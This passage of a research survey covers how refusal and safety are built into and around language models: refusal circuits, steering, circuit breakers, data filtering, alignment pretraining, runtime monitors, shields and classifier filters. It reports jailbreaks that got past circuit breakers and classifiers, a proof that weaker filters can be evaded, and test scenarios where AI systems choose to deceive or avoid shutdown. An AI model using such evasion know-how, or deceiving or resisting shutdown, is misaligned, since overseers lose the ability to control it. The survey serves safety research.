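To find the parts of each network that matter for refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activation of one component with its activation on a harmless prompt, and measured how the output changed. Let *L* be the model's preference for a typical refusing word over a typical complying one. The effect of a component is

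(*L*(patched) − *L*(harmful)) / (*L*(harmless) − *L*(harmful))

An effect of 1 means replacing this one component shifts the preference all the way to its value on the harmless prompt, and an effect of 0 means the replacement changes nothing. A negative effect means the component was working against refusal.

The training method affected the results differently across models. In Llama, the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning came from one attention head, which worked against refusal (−0.33). After reasoning training, it came from one MLP (+0.90), and after ORPO the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly across the tested components, with effects from +0.24 to +0.47, while reasoning training spread it unevenly. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three training methods.

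Some of these maps are more stable than others. When the researchers resampled their 256 pairs of prompts, the ranking of components stayed nearly the same for Gemma with reasoning training (a correlation of 0.93) but changed considerably for Gemma with ORPO (0.39). The second correlation is low partly because effects in that model are spread evenly, so the components' ranks change easily. Still, an engineer could not confidently name that model's most important component, and a map of one model is a poor guide to another that had the same training.

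### The trilemma

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a good inhibitor should have three properties, and that none of the methods they tested achieves all of them:

- Distributed encoding: refusal does not depend on a few components.
- Separability: making the model safer does not reduce its general ability.
- Granular correctability: engineers can correct the safety behaviour by adjusting a small part of the network.

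If refusal is spread across many components, it should be hard to correct by adjusting just one. This was the case in Gemma after supervised fine-tuning, where strengthening refusal through a single attention head barely reduced harmful answers. Refusal was not easy to correct in Llama either, even though it was concentrated in one dominant head. The same kind of adjustment to that head made the model repeat itself in loops.

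The argument for a three-way trade-off is less convincing. Nguyen and colleagues count ORPO's over-refusal as a failure of separability, but refusing harmless requests is not the same as losing general ability. They object to reasoning training mainly because writing out the reasoning requires more computation for each answer, which is not one of the three properties. The trilemma is based on nine trained models of 8 to 9 billion weights, and the study does not rule out a method that achieves all three.

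### Adding a vector

Developers can also leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model runs. The simplest way, activation steering, adds a fixed vector:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is a direction such as the refusal direction, and α sets the strength. Nguyen and colleagues steered their models towards refusal and measured the effect on 250 WildJailbreak requests. In Gemma with reasoning training, steering at the layers where the refusal direction was most pronounced cut harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points, compared with only 5.8 points at the layers with the largest patching effects. Finding the layers that matter most for a behaviour evidently does not identify the best layers for controlling it.

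The loss of ability varied widely between models. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. Llama with supervised fine-tuning scored only 35.5% on the sample of 200 questions before steering, and fell to 16.5% at a strength of 5 and 0.0% at a strength of 10. Random guessing would score about 25%, so by then the model was no longer giving usable answers. Qwen lost much of its accuracy at the layers where steering worked best. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that in Llama the same parts of the network serve both safety and factual recall, so changing one disrupts the other.

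Persona vectors apply the same operation to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is again a difference of averages, which an automated procedure can compute from a written description of the trait:

*v* = mean(*h* when the model shows the trait) − mean(*h* when it does not)

A negative α suppresses the trait. Developers can use this to counteract a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident, or monitor the trait through the projection onto *v*. But steering with a constant α pushes every response equally, including those that wouldn't have shown the trait, so it risks the same kind of damage to the model's abilities that Nguyen and colleagues measured for refusal.

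### The assistant axis and capping

A more selective method intervenes only when an activation leaves its normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it for a chat model's default persona. They had three open models, of 27 to 70 billion weights, answer questions as the default assistant and in 275 other roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction, the assistant axis.

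Models drifted along this axis in ordinary use. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, they stayed close to the assistant end, but they moved away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. Models farther from the assistant end tended to give more harmful answers on the next turn (a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52).

Steering towards the assistant end reduces harmful answers. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) steered Qwen3-32B this way in nine languages, using prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character. The share of harmful requests that received clear and useful help fell from 51.1% to 22.9%.

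Capping replaces the constant push with a conditional one:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection onto the assistant axis *v* is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2*v* to bring the projection up to 5. Although the method is called a cap, it sets a lower limit on the projection. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, roughly where the default assistant lies, and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

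The cap cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the result is probably somewhat better than it would be on new ones. Without the cap, the prompts drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly 26% to 35%.

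The researchers also replayed several long conversations with the cap on. In one, Llama had eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, it treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These replays illustrate the cap's effect but don't measure it, and the users were simulated.

Lu and colleagues derived their threshold from English data, so it may not fit other languages. Yoo and colleagues extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two separate English extractions. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary assistant behaviour lay below the English threshold, generally furthest below in languages with little text on the web. A cap set at the English threshold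 would therefore alter normal responses in every one of these languages.

Yoo and colleagues measured where the default states lie but did not test how the cap would affect the answers, so the practical harm is unknown. Their steering results suggest that the direction carries over from English to other languages better than the threshold does. When they steered towards the assistant end, each language's own axis did only slightly better than the English one, and the difference was statistically significant at only one steering strength. Developers could calibrate a threshold for each language, but they would first have to realise that language matters, and they may overlook other differences between their calibration data and actual use.

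### Circuit breakers

Steering and capping need extra software to adjust the activations on every run. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead trained the model so that its internal states break down when it starts to produce harmful text. Their circuit breaker is therefore an inhibitor within the model, not an external cutoff.

The training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let *h₀* be the copy's activation on some text and *h* the activation of the model in training. There are two losses, quantities that training tries to make small:

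- On harmful text: *L₁* = max(0, cos(*h₀*, *h*))
- On text whose handling should stay the same: *L₂* = ‖*h₀* − *h*‖

The total training loss is *c₁L₁* + *c₂L₂*. *L₁* pushes the model's state on harmful text until it is at right angles to the original state, which leaves the network without the pattern it needs to continue the text. *L₂* preserves everything else, including existing refusals. Training starts with all the weight on *L₁* and gradually shifts weight to *L₂* until the two count equally.

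Zou and colleagues tested two models on harmful requests, both plain and under nine kinds of attack. Averaged over these ten conditions, circuit breakers reduced harmful compliance from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Scores on a ten-point test of conversation fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama. Another version of Mistral, trained on examples of attacks to resist them, complied 31.7% of the time and scored only 6.00 on the conversation test. The most effective attack still succeeded against the circuit-breaker version of Mistral 23.3% of the time.

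The main advantage of the method over training on particular requests is that designers do not have to foresee every input that might lead to harm. They need examples of the harmful output, and the training should then work however the model came to produce it. Because the disruption can occur at any point in a response, the method also addresses the shallowness of ordinary refusal training. But designers still have to foresee the kinds of harm, because the training has no examples of kinds they did not think of.

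Those results came from the developers of the method. Schwinn (2024) re-evaluated the models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and reported a 100% success rate for an attacker with access to their internals. Schwinn concludes that the original claims of robustness against such an attacker may be overstated, although Zou and colleagues had described this attacker as unrealistically strong. The result matters most for open models, whose internals are available to everyone. For a model available only through a company's website, the other figures are more relevant, though they cover only the attacks that the developers chose to try.

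### Refusal and safety as a whole

Refusal has a direction, a few components may account for much of it, and in Gemma researchers could adjust it without affecting general knowledge. Finding refusal in particular components supports the view that some refusal behaviour is modular in the models tested, but it does not show that safety as a whole works this way or that other models share the arrangement. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, advises against concluding from this research that safety training merely attaches a filter to an otherwise unchanged model.

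Several of the results above support their caution. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant end of the axis, refusals increased only slightly, and in most cases the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. A model can therefore behave safely without refusing, and a search for refusal components would miss whatever produces that behaviour. Some of that behaviour also originates before post-training. When Lu and colleagues used the axis from finished chat models to steer the corresponding base models, the base models increasingly described themselves in supportive roles such as therapist or consultant. The assistant persona seems to build on characters that the model had already learned from ordinary text.

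The measurements are also narrow. Activation patching, as Nguyen and colleagues used it, detects components that behave differently on harmful and harmless prompts and that affect whether the model chooses a refusing or a complying word. It would miss a component that made the model more careful on every prompt, and because it measures the start of the answer, it would also miss one that acted only halfway through a long task.

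If a developer relies on refusal to prevent a particular harm, and refusal depends on a few components, the restraint is fragile even if the model's other good behaviour is deeply embedded. If an agent goes wrong during a task nobody would think to refuse, the refusal components may be irrelevant, and the developer needs evidence about the rest of the network.

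## Restraint added afterwards compared with restraint built in earlier

Refusal training, steering and circuit breakers all act on a model that has finished pretraining, and they tend to leave its abilities in place. Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the text the model learns from. If timing matters, safety built in during pretraining should survive later training better than safety added at the end. Several teams have tested this by training closely matched models from scratch, though the expense has kept those models small.

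### Leaving dangerous material out

Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before the model can learn from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They listed specialist terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of their method removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining text. A milder version used a small classifier to let harmless documents back in during the last stage of pretraining. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

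The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text, and added circuit breakers to an unfiltered model. On the harder of two tests of the removed subject, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer. Circuit breakers suppressed knowledge of the subject slightly better on the other test, but they quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated encyclopaedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. Filtered models also withstood retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount of training.

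Data filtering may work better at larger scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the largest model trained without the unwanted tokens was only as good at the targeted subject as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced ability in neighbouring areas of biology.

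### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by further training a pretrained model until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, applied a common unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a chat model, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. Its score on questions about hazardous biology rose from 28.07% to 36.25%. One of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, fine-tuned on the same mathematics, rose only from 24.63% to 25.19%, about what guessing would achieve.

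School mathematics contains no biology, so the unlearned model had most likely kept some of the knowledge. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the two models had different pretraining and Zephyr was generally more capable. O'Brien and colleagues also cite findings that unlearning can damage other abilities and that its success is difficult to evaluate.

### What data filtering cannot remove

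A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and found that models trained on filtered data answered them well if the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search tool might therefore find much of what its developers left out. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same tool could find the information directly, so the model would add little. That seems right for a simple fact, but less so for a task that requires the model to combine many sources.

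Data filtering also seems to work better for limiting what a model knows than for limiting how it behaves. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to push into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests needs no special knowledge. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

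A model can also work out something harmful from harmless material. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. The models were allowed to describe a drug's side effects but not to name a drug that would cause a particular injury. The team removed every example of naming such a drug from pretraining, yet after harmless fine-tuning the model still answered 43.2% of requests to do so. It had learned which drug causes which injury and could work backwards from the injury to the drug. Removing the side effects as well brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

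Real harms usually take more than one step of reasoning, so the figures may not apply to them. The dilemma still does, and it is worse for harms that need only ordinary skills. An agent that wipes a company's records uses the same commands as one that deletes old files, and a fraudulent letter takes the same writing skill as an honest one. Developers cannot filter out those skills without making the model useless.

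### Adding examples of good conduct

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added text to the training data instead of removing it. They suspected that models pick up expectations about how an AI system behaves from stories and articles about AI in that data. They generated documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well, and made these about 1% of the training text. They trained other models on unaltered text, on text with most discussion of AI removed, or on text with added stories of AI systems behaving badly. All the models had 6.9 billion weights.

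Each test scenario offered two actions, one of them bad, such as deceiving someone or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the model trained on unaltered text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%, adding bad examples raised it to 51%, and adding good examples lowered it to 9%. The last result is less surprising because the researchers had written the added documents around these same scenarios. But on 1,503 further questions with no matching documents, good examples still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

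The effect persisted after both models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. The good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. They also found that good examples did not prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly unsafe data, so the protection is limited even for the kind of conduct it was meant to improve.

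### Safety reflection during pretraining

Li and colleagues taught models to check text as they write it. They divided the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a short verdict after each, "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. Each unsafe verdict came with an end-of-text marker, so the model learned to stop there. Post-training used the same format. This method is an inhibitor, despite its resemblance to an override, because the verdict comes from the same weights as the answer and further training can change both.

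The team compared reflection in both stages with reflection in post-training alone, using models with 1.7 billion weights. Starting reflection early raised the share of unsafe responses that the model recognised from 80.4% to 91.2%, but also slightly increased false alarms. Both versions withstood fine-tuning on harmless data, but only the model with early reflection kept most of its protection after fine-tuning on harmful data.

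These results assume that the provider controls both the fine-tuning and how the model runs, so it can mix in a few original safety examples and prompt the model to begin its check. Without those two measures, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Reflection learned in pretraining was evidently not enough to protect a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

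### The same material, early or late

Li and colleagues' comparison does not separate timing from quantity, because reflection in both stages involves more safety training than reflection in one. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a test that isolates timing better. They wrote a constitution, a statement of the values an assistant should have, and used another model to generate short first-person reflections, guided by the constitution, on about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on these reflections from the start of pretraining, while another was trained on exactly the same reflections only in the final stage of pretraining. Both then had the same post-training.

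The early start gave better results on questions about the constitution and on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Its advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens to 19 points for models with 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. But the late start was at least as good for resisting harmful requests.

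Tice and colleagues had found a smaller benefit from starting early. The final rate of bad choices was 15.2% when they added their documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, and 13.2% when they added them throughout. The benefit may have been smaller because their documents closely resembled the test scenarios, whereas Minder and colleagues tested whether values carried over to unfamiliar ones. Chance may also play a part, since Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their training runs with different random starting points.

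Introducing safety examples partway through pretraining sometimes works better than including them from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of rewritten harmful text, refusals and warning labels, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. Before that, the models were trained only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were safest immediately after pretraining. When the software discarded continuations that the model was likely to label harmful, starting at 0% worked best. Models trained only on safe text throughout were the least safe before post-training, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise harm. A later start also meant fewer safety examples in total, so the results reflect quantity as well as timing.

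### Transferring built-in safety to another model

Restraints built in early can take a lot of computing to revise. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, even though their models were far behind the best of the time. A developer who later discovers a gap in the pretraining data may have to train the model again from the start.

Shang and colleagues tried to avoid this cost by transferring safety from a model that already had it. Their teacher was SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights whose developers had rewritten unsafe pretraining text and added refusals and moral explanations. The main student was a model of the same design with ordinary pretraining. The student wrote its own answers, and at each position *l* the method compared its next-token probabilities *p_l* with the teacher's, *q_l*. Training then reduced the total divergence:

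Σ KL(*p_l* ‖ *q_l*)

The teacher therefore corrected the student's own mistakes. A second training objective preserved the student's general abilities. The team then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests, averaged over four tests.

| Model | Harmful compliance before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
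| SafeLM, with safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Student, safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student imitating SafeLM's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student corrected by a teacher with only late safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| Student corrected by SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

Only correction by SafeLM made the student's safety much more durable. The other two forms of teaching seemed to work at first but failed after fine-tuning, so a developer who tested the student only before fine-tuning would have missed the difference.

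The benefit was smaller for larger students from the Llama family. After fine-tuning, harmful compliance was 11.57% for a student with 3 billion weights, compared with 18.74% for the same model with ordinary safety training. For a student with 8 billion weights, the figures were 11.86% and 16.66%. In a separate test with the original student, the benefit disappeared when at least 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, although SafeLM itself remained much safer.

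These results complicate the case for early intervention, because the student received its durable safety after pretraining. The timing of training evidently matters, but so do what late training teaches and which answers it uses. The method still needs a teacher with built-in safety, and Shang and colleagues had only one to test.

### Whether early and late measures add up

Tice and colleagues describe alignment pretraining as a complement to post-training. On their main test, post-training did not erase the early benefit, but it did not add to it either. The model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time both before and after post-training. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it did slightly worse after post-training than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their post-training data, which dealt mainly with misuse by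 people, such as requests for toxic content, and the test, which dealt with AI systems seeking power or deceiving their users.

The evidence that combining two measures gives more protection is stronger where they cover different weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with circuit breakers. Filtering kept the dangerous knowledge out of the weights, and circuit breakers made the model worse at using such knowledge when a prompt supplied it. Together they resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone, although no combination withstood every attack.

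Early values can also depend on late training to take effect, and work by Minder and colleagues suggests that neither stage can replace the other. They found that their early reflections improved choices in moral dilemmas only if post-training used answers in the same reflective style. Increasing the share of safety examples in post-training made models better at resisting harmful requests but hardly changed their performance on the constitution or the dilemmas.

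Adding safety reflections early in pretraining did not protect refusals from later training either. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early models showed no clear advantage. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, including those with no safety reflections in pretraining. This remedy needs few extra examples, but whoever does the fine-tuning has to apply it, and a developer that has released a model's weights cannot make others do so.

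## Filters and rule checks outside the model

Further training can weaken any restraint stored in a model's weights, whether developers built it in early or added it late. Filters and rule checks avoid this problem because they work outside the model. A filter on a company's servers applies the same test to the model's output before and after fine-tuning. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

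### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce by observing each step of a running program and halting it just before a violation. Firewalls and file access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program would do next or might have done instead.

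Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that some bad event never happens. A run that breaks the rule does so at a definite point, and nothing that follows can repair it. Let σ be a run and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. A set Γ of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every run σ outside Γ,

there is an *i* such that no continuation of σ[..*i*] belongs to Γ.

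One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. Once the program has done so, the monitor halts it if it tries to send a message.

A rule that every paying customer must receive the service is not a safety property, because the seller might still deliver at the next step, however long the customer has waited. A violation is therefore never certain at any point, and halting the seller would only make delivery impossible.

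A monitor also cannot enforce secrecy, because whether a reply gives away a secret depends on what the system would have replied if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Developers can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file, but this also blocks harmless messages. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions, rather than only halt the program, can enforce some rules beyond safety properties.

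A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody may wait longer than ten seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider also assumes that the monitor detects every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the monitor's designers have to identify them all. This is especially difficult when the program is an AI agent that can write and run its own code.

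### Building a shield

Halting a system one step before a violation can be too late. A car heading for a cliff has to slow down well before the edge. A shield deals with this by using a model of the environment to block actions from which harm could no longer be avoided. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to build one for an agent that learns from rewards by trial and error. One of their examples is a controller that opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot-water tank. The construction has four steps:

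1. Model the environment. The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The model can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real tank might do.
2. Mark the unsafe states. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.
3. Find the states from which harm is unavoidable. Start with the set *W* of all safe states. Remove every state in which, for some possible behaviour of the tank, all the available actions lead out of *W*. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
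4. Block the dangerous actions. If δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is the state that follows when the controller takes action *a* in state *g* after observing *l*, the shield allows only the actions for which δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is in *W*.

For the tank, combining the model with the rules gives 602 states. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in that time up to 6 litres could flow in while none flows out.

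A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or it can replace a forbidden action with an allowed one. Replacement works on an already trained agent without changing it. Neither method requires the designers to understand how the agent chooses its actions, which makes shields attractive for systems that nobody fully understands. But the shield has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield corrected.

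Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rules hold for every input as long as the real environment does only what the model allows. This is a conditional guarantee of the third strength. They also prove that the shield is no stricter than necessary, because it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then make a violation unavoidable.

In many environments, no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that works with probabilities and lets users set different risk thresholds for the shield. In one of its test worlds, a slippery cliff, the agent has to reach a goal without sliding into lava. The tool automatically generates its model of the world from the simulation, but a robot's designers must build their model of the physical world from measurements and assumptions.

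### A correct proof and a slippery floor

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

*v*² / (2*a*) = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre

A robot's designers build a shield that lets it drive until it is 1.2 metres from the wall and then forces it to brake. They prove that the robot never hits the wall on the floor they modelled.

On a wet floor, the robot can brake at only 1 m/s². It now needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop, but the shield still allows it to come within 1.2 metres of the wall before braking, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second. This happens because the model left out wet floors, even though the proof and the shield's program contain no mistakes.

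The designers could assume the slipperiest floor the robot might meet and force it to brake 2 metres from the wall. It would then be safe on both floors, but it would stop unnecessarily early on dry ones and might be unable to work in narrow spaces. They could instead add a sensor that measures grip, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor. Slippery floors may not be the only thing the designers left out. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the robot travels another 0.2 metres, which uses up the entire safety margin even on a dry floor.

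### Handing over to a simple controller

The Simplex architecture takes control away from the agent, whereas a shield blocks individual actions and otherwise leaves the agent in control. Crenshaw (2008) traces Simplex to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and describes it as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the traditional Simplex design. An advanced controller, which may contain faults, normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system and switches to a baseline controller if necessary. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, so safety does not depend on the advanced controller.

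As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the baseline controller needs only a simple, verified way of keeping the system safe or returning it to safety. It does not have to be able to do the advanced controller's job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground and uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup.

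In the traditional design, the baseline controller stays in control once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that can return control to a neural network and retrains the network after it produces a potentially unsafe command. Mehmood and colleagues (2021) remove the need to verify the baseline controller in advance. Their baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands, and the decision module checks the sequence at runtime and stores it for use if needed.

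All these versions still need a way to predict when to switch. If the robot's decision module was designed for a dry floor and the floor was wet, it would hand over too late for even a perfect braking controller to prevent the collision.

An AI agent that works on a computer also needs a safe fallback, which may be hard to find. A robot can usually brake, but an agent halfway through moving a company's records has no equally obvious safe action, and stopping the whole system may leave the records incomplete.

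### Learned filters around language models

Developers cannot model a conversation as precisely as a physical system such as a water tank, so they cannot list the states in which a chemistry lesson turns into help with a weapon. Instead, they usually train a second network to recognise harmful text. Like the model it checks, this filter can make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a well-documented example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers write a constitution, here a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block or allow. A language model uses this list to generate training examples for two filters. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the guarded model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway through.

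People hired to attack an early version of Anthropic's filters spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it. None found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would draw detailed answers to all the forbidden questions in the test. However, this version refused too many harmless requests. An improved version reduced the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% without filters to 4.4%. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, four participants got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

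*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. Classifiers that need little compute screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The developers report that the system uses a fortieth of the compute of their baseline, which ran a compute-heavy classifier on every exchange. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 23.7%, which was measured relative to a model with no classifiers. The new system refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use, and attackers spent over 1,700 hours testing it.

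A filter that refuses 0.05% of requests will refuse 5,000 out of ten million. If 1 in 100,000 requests were harmful, only 100 of those ten million would be, so at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. Each mistake may be a minor inconvenience, but the number of mistakes limits how strict developers can make a filter that covers all traffic, which is why they often restrict such filters to the most serious harms.

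### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Because a filter has to check every request, developers want it to use much less compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are a cryptographic tool for locking a message so that opening it takes a chosen amount of computing, which cannot be shortened by using many computers at once. The sender can create the puzzle quickly. The best-known version, from 1996, requires the solver to calculate

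*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Without knowing the primes, the solver has to square a number and take the remainder *t* times in succession, as far as anyone knows. The sender knows the primes and can use them to shrink the exponent first, which makes the calculation short even if *t* is in the trillions. The assumption that others have no shortcut is standard in cryptography but unproven. Quantum computers would break this version, though researchers have proposed alternatives that may withstand them.

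Ball and colleagues show that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model *M*′ and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than *M*′ can tell apart from the harmless ones. Roughly, the harmful request is locked in a puzzle that *M*′ has time to solve and the filter does not. Such a filter could block all the harmful prompts only by blocking harmless ones too.

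Further proofs cover models that cooperate with a malicious user, for example by sharing a secret key. In these cases, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail, and the proofs rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions. Such cooperation could arise if someone tampered with a model during training.

Another theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, including filters more powerful than the model, but it relies on an unusual definition of harm. Whether an answer is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in it that no efficient program could solve. This definition might fit a complicated plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, but it fits poorly with instructions for making a weapon, which are dangerous because people can understand and follow them.

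Ball and colleagues prove that some model defeats every filter that uses little computation, which is a narrower result than their conclusion that external filters cannot make AI systems safe. The theorem does not establish that every model defeats such filters, or how often harmful prompts would get past a filter around an ordinary model. They acknowledge that *M*′ may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks. One such flaw, in programs that manage money on the Ethereum network, allowed thieves to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

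The main theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that developers who had such a filter and could trust it would have little reason to keep the untrusted model. The theorem also does not rule out filters that use the model's internal activity, which could work because a model that solves a puzzle has to represent the solution somewhere. Cunningham and colleagues' system already does this in part, using simple classifiers that read the guarded model's activations. Finally, the theorem does not apply to overrides that limit what a model can do regardless of the prompt, such as disconnecting its computer from the outside world.

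### Harm that levels off above zero

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested whether a filter with more computing power would eventually eliminate harmful answers. Their simplest filter drew several answers from a model and chose the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. They varied the number of answers from 1 to 64, using prompts about cybersecurity and prompts from a public collection of unsafe requests. The table gives the share of chosen answers that they counted as harmful.

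| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion weights | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

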